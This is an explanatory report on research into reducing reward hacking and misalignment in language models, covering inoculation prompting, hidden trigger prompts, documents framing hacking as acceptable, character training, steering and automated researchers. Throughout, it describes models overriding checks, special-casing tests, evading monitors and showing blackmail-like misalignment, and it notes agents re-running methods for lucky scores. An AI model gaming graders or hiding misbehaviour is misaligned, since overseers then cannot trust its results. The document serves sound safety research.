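Khalifa and colleagues put similar prohibitions into the training prompts for the number puzzle. Hacking fell quickly, but so did the honest success rate, which settled near 40% with a mild prohibition and dropped to zero with a strict one. An engineer who tracked only the hacking rate would have missed this drop and judged the strict prohibition a success.

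### Asking for the behaviour during training

Inoculation prompting takes the opposite approach. The developer tells the model during training that the exploit is allowed, or even requests it, so that the model does not learn to use it when no such permission is given. Wichers and colleagues describe a version for fine-tuning on example answers:

1. Write an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour, such as code that works on the given test case and fails on all other inputs.
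2. Insert the instruction into every training prompt, and leave the example answers unchanged.
3. Train the model on these pairs as usual.
4. Remove the instruction when people use the model.

The ten-task illustration helps explain why this might work. In that example, training raised the log-odds of exploiting a flaw from −4 to +4, mostly by raising the shared tendency $s$, and the chance of exploiting an untrained task reached 96%. If every training prompt instead requests the exploit, and the model obeys well enough to start at +2, training has to add only 2. If training makes the smallest total change, divided between $s$, a number for the instruction and the ten task-specific numbers, $s$ rises by just 0.95. The model then exploits an untrained task about 5% of the time when the instruction is absent. If the model had ignored the instruction at first, training would have had to add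 all 8, and the model would exploit an untrained task 45% of the time without the instruction.

An inoculation prompt that brings out the behaviour before training should protect better, and Wichers and colleagues found this in four of five cases, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. In the fifth, no prompt made the untrained model hack, so this method could not be used to choose between prompts, though several still helped. With two of the four prompts, the model wrote more correct programs after training entirely on hacked solutions than before, perhaps because it still learned to follow instructions and write proper code.

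The illustration leaves out what the instruction means. Any fixed sentence could have its own number in it, but unrelated instructions, such as one not to write in C#, worked much worse. Small changes in wording also mattered. In the maths experiment, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked far better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond".

In Countdown-Code, Khalifa and colleagues used inoculation with reinforcement learning. Their training prompt described the loophole, explaining that overriding the check would pass the test. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B hacked nearly 100% of the time with this text and almost never once the researchers removed it. When trained without the text, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had hacked over 96% of the time.

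With inoculation, however, honest success fell early in training and only partly recovered, probably because a model that is mostly hacking gets little practice at solving puzzles. The penalty and the filtered data preserved more of that skill. Repairing the reward or the data is therefore the better choice for an exploit that engineers can detect. Inoculation is more useful when they know roughly what the exploit is but can't reliably catch it.

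#### Less hacking or less misalignment?

Inoculation can also limit the broader misalignment that may follow from hacking, even if the hacking continues. According to *Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025), changing a single line of the system prompt during reinforcement learning reduced final misalignment by 75–90%, although the models hacked over 99% of the time. The proposed explanation is that permission to hack weakens the link models learn in pretraining between hacking and bad character.

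Jose and Stastny found the same effect in Llama-3.3-70B. Models that learned to hack with permission scored about as low on misalignment as models that never learned to hack. But Golechha and colleagues, at AISI, had seen no measurable benefit in the models they tested. Those models were less consistently misaligned to begin with, so there was less for inoculation to prevent.

The evidence on hacking itself is also mixed. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites work by Wong and colleagues in which inoculation only partly protected against reward hacking in reinforcement learning. It also cites an analysis by Riché and Warncke that attributes part of the benefit to training under any fixed prompt. A model may learn to associate a behaviour with a prompt that was present throughout training, and then show less of the behaviour when the prompt is missing. That would fit the illustration,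 but it leaves open what else might bring the behaviour back.

#### When a similar prompt brings it back

*Conditional misalignment* tests this by giving models prompts that resemble the training prompts. After inoculation, a system prompt with a similar form could trigger misaligned answers even if it meant the opposite. The effect was smaller, but didn't disappear, when models trained on their own outputs, which is closer to reinforcement learning, or on examples with reasoning.

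Ordinary good examples can hide misalignment in the same way. After GPT-4o was fine-tuned on 20% insecure code and 80% normal conversation, fewer than 0.4% of its answers to general questions were misaligned, but the rate was 22.3% when a system prompt asked for the answers as Python strings. Training on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 good examples also left misalignment that prompts with code-related cues could bring out. For the support agent, a suitable check would be to format calendar requests like tickets in the old system and see whether early confirmations return.

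Developers can try to control what triggers the behaviour. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* describes a proposal to add a password to the inoculation instruction, so that the developer can block the password after release. This helps only if no other cues trigger the behaviour.

The developer also has to know what to ask for. In *how hard is it to inoculate against misalignment*, a 2026 post, Jose reports that more complex traits seemed to need detailed instructions. In one case, the only prompt he found that worked drew heavily on the prompt that had generated the training data. A developer who knows only that an agent is sometimes pushy doesn't have that much detail.

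Despite these limits, inoculation is already in commercial use. According to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Anthropic wrote in its risk reports that it used the method to train Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview.

### Documents that call hacking acceptable

Permission in a prompt works only while the developer controls that prompt. Jose and Stastny therefore tested whether a model could learn beforehand that hacking is acceptable and carry this belief into later training. They generated about 56,000 documents in which reward hacking helps developers find and fix weaknesses, and trained Llama-3.3-70B on these and an equal number of ordinary documents. One of the generated documents, a magazine article, retold the story of the boat that drove in circles and presented such exploits as a basis for trustworthy AI.

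Judging by the model's answers, this worked. It described reward hacking favourably, kept to that view under hostile questioning, and judged its own hacked solutions more kindly. The researchers then trained it in the coding environment with the wrong tests, where it learned to hack. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 in four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 in five runs without the documents. The documents seem to have made the side effects worse rather than protecting the model.

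Part of this gap existed before the model learned to hack, because the documents alone had greatly raised its score on Monitor Disruption, the blackmail test. With that test excluded, learning to hack still raised the document-trained model's score by 0.134, compared with only 0.033 for the original model.

Jose and Stastny suggest that documents can create a new association, as in their experiment on ethical reasoning, more easily than they can override an old one. The link between hacking and bad character presumably comes from pretraining, which used far more text than the 200 million tokens in these documents. The new documents may have strengthened the old link, because they repeatedly mentioned hacking and alignment together. The researchers used one model and one environment, and they acknowledge that more or better documents might work.

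The mismatch between the model's answers and its later behaviour is a serious warning for anyone checking whether a remedy for a drive has worked. The support agent could say every time that customers' problems matter more than closed tickets, and its answers could still be almost useless for predicting what it will learn from its next grader.

### Training a character under an opposing reward

Character training is meant to give a model a consistent set of values, usually from a written constitution. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested how well this training holds up when later training rewards the model for breaking its rules. Their constitutions for gpt-oss-20b included a rule never to game an evaluation. They trained the model first on documents about the rules, then on its own answers that followed them, and then with reinforcement learning, using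 a judge that rewarded answers in line with the constitution.

Next, the researchers trained the original model and two character-trained versions in coding environments that rewarded hacking. They took these environments from the earlier experiment that had produced frequent hacking without much broader misalignment. They measured hacking with ImpossibleBench, a set of programming tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so a model can pass only by hacking or by writing a special case for the tests.

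On one part of ImpossibleBench, the original model's hack rate rose from 3% to 38%. The character-trained models also learned to hack. Mixing questions about the constitution into roughly a quarter of each training step, with the judge still rewarding good answers, didn't reduce the hacking. Whether the constitution gave a reason for its rules also made little difference.

On School of Reward Hacks, however, the character-trained models hacked about half as often as the original model, even after the same training. Its tasks are short written exercises, such as a thank-you note that earns marks for words like "grateful", and have little in common with the coding environments.

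The character training may itself have been fairly narrow, so this result doesn't necessarily show a broad good character surviving a narrow bad habit. Before any training to hack, the character-trained models hacked less than the original model on School of Reward Hacks, but about as often on the harder coding part of ImpossibleBench. The constitution questions were single-turn conversations, like the School of Reward Hacks tasks. Each kind of training may therefore have mainly affected tasks like its own.

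On either reading, a single number for a model's honesty would be misleading. Good results on written exercises are weak evidence of how a model will behave when coding under a flawed grader, and hacking on code doesn't mean that character training has failed everywhere. Khursheed and colleagues suggest that constitution training might work better in longer tasks with tools. The support agent, for example, would practise patience while using real ticket systems and calendars instead of answering questions about patience.

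On the harder coding tasks, language-model monitors also caught a smaller share of the character-trained models' hacks than of the original model's, apparently because the character-trained models hacked on tasks where hacks are harder to spot. The study covers one 20-billion-parameter model, with one round of character training per constitution. Every coding environment was hackable, so a real training run with mostly sound graders would put less pressure on the character.

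### Steering internal activity

Developers can also try to change a disposition by altering the model's internal activity. Persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, are directions in this activity that correspond to character traits. A developer can use one to monitor a trait, or as a steering vector to strengthen or weaken it.

Jose and Stastny group this kind of steering with inoculation prompting when developers use it during training. In both cases, the developer supplies the trait during training, which puts less pressure on the model to build it into its parameters, and removes the steering or prompt afterwards. Unlike prompting, steering doesn't require anyone to describe the trait in words that the model will follow. But in reinforcement learning the model learns from its own outputs, which both methods change. Jose and Stastny warn that this can distort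 what the model learns, for instance by speeding up reward hacking.

The later steering experiments described above reduced hacking while a model was running, though in one case the model also became somewhat worse at solving problems. This steering does not change the model's parameters, so the tendency to hack should return when the steering stops. A lasting remedy would have to build the change into the model.

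It is also unclear whether a drive has its own direction in the model's activations. Many texts illustrate the trait "takes shortcuts", but the support agent's drive is to get items closed. To look for a matching direction, engineers could compare the model's activations on pairs of replies, one that leaves a matter open for a good reason and one that closes it anyway. They would then need to check that weakening this direction stops the agent from finding new ways to close items, and that the agent still closes the tickets it has solved.

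### What automated researchers found

Most of these experiments test one remedy on one or two failures. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents search for remedies to ten failures: sycophancy, jailbreaks (harmful requests in disguise), prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data), power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty.

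For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research, proposed a method, trained a small open model with it for about half an hour, and saw the scores before trying again. The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}.$$

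Raising a benchmark score from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the gap to a perfect 1.0. The agents had to maximise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on each of three to five benchmarks. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third, the ordinary average is 53% but the geometric mean is 0, so a method can't score well by fixing only one version of a failure.

Most of the methods were familiar. For sycophancy, 98% trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which makes the better of two answers more likely relative to the worse. For jailbreaks, the agents combined further fine-tuning with edits to a direction in the model's internal activity associated with refusing. This is the study's closest result to steering, but it doesn't separate the effect of the edits from the effect of the fine-tuning.

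Chen and colleagues found that the leading method for every failure beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Selected methods also reduced the failures in almost all of the Petri conversations and worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. When the agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise, which supports using varied situations to correct dispositions as well as misgeneralised goals.

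For reward hacking, the agents optimised tests that included tampering with a marking scheme, and the unseen benchmark was a set of text adventures where earning points conflicts with ethics. That is a fairly large change of setting, but none of these benchmarks involved long programming tasks with a grader to exploit, which is where Khursheed's character-trained models did badly.

The methods also had side effects. Scores for following precise instructions fell for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, and the reward-hacking method lowered the model's score on school mathematics by 10 points. The study rejected only methods that caused a clear loss of ability, and its tests were too small to reliably detect drops of less than about 11 to 13 points.

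Anthropic's *automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, compared with 20% for human researchers. The humans had up to eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, whereas the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues also confirmed reward hacking by the agents in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these involved re-running the same method in the hope of a lucky score, and none of the methods the paper reported came from cheating.

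In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Training on about 2,400 examples raised the early version's score on a Petri audit of all ten failures to 65%, close to the released model's 72%. This is a weaker test of generality than the unseen benchmarks because Sonnet 5 was optimising for that same audit.

The agents in this study reduced ten failures without knowing how any of them had arisen, so diagnosis may be unnecessary for a finished model whose failures already have good benchmarks. But companies keep training their models, and Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. If a later grader rewards the old behaviour, the character-training results suggest that the model will learn it again, at least on tasks like the ones where it is rewarded.
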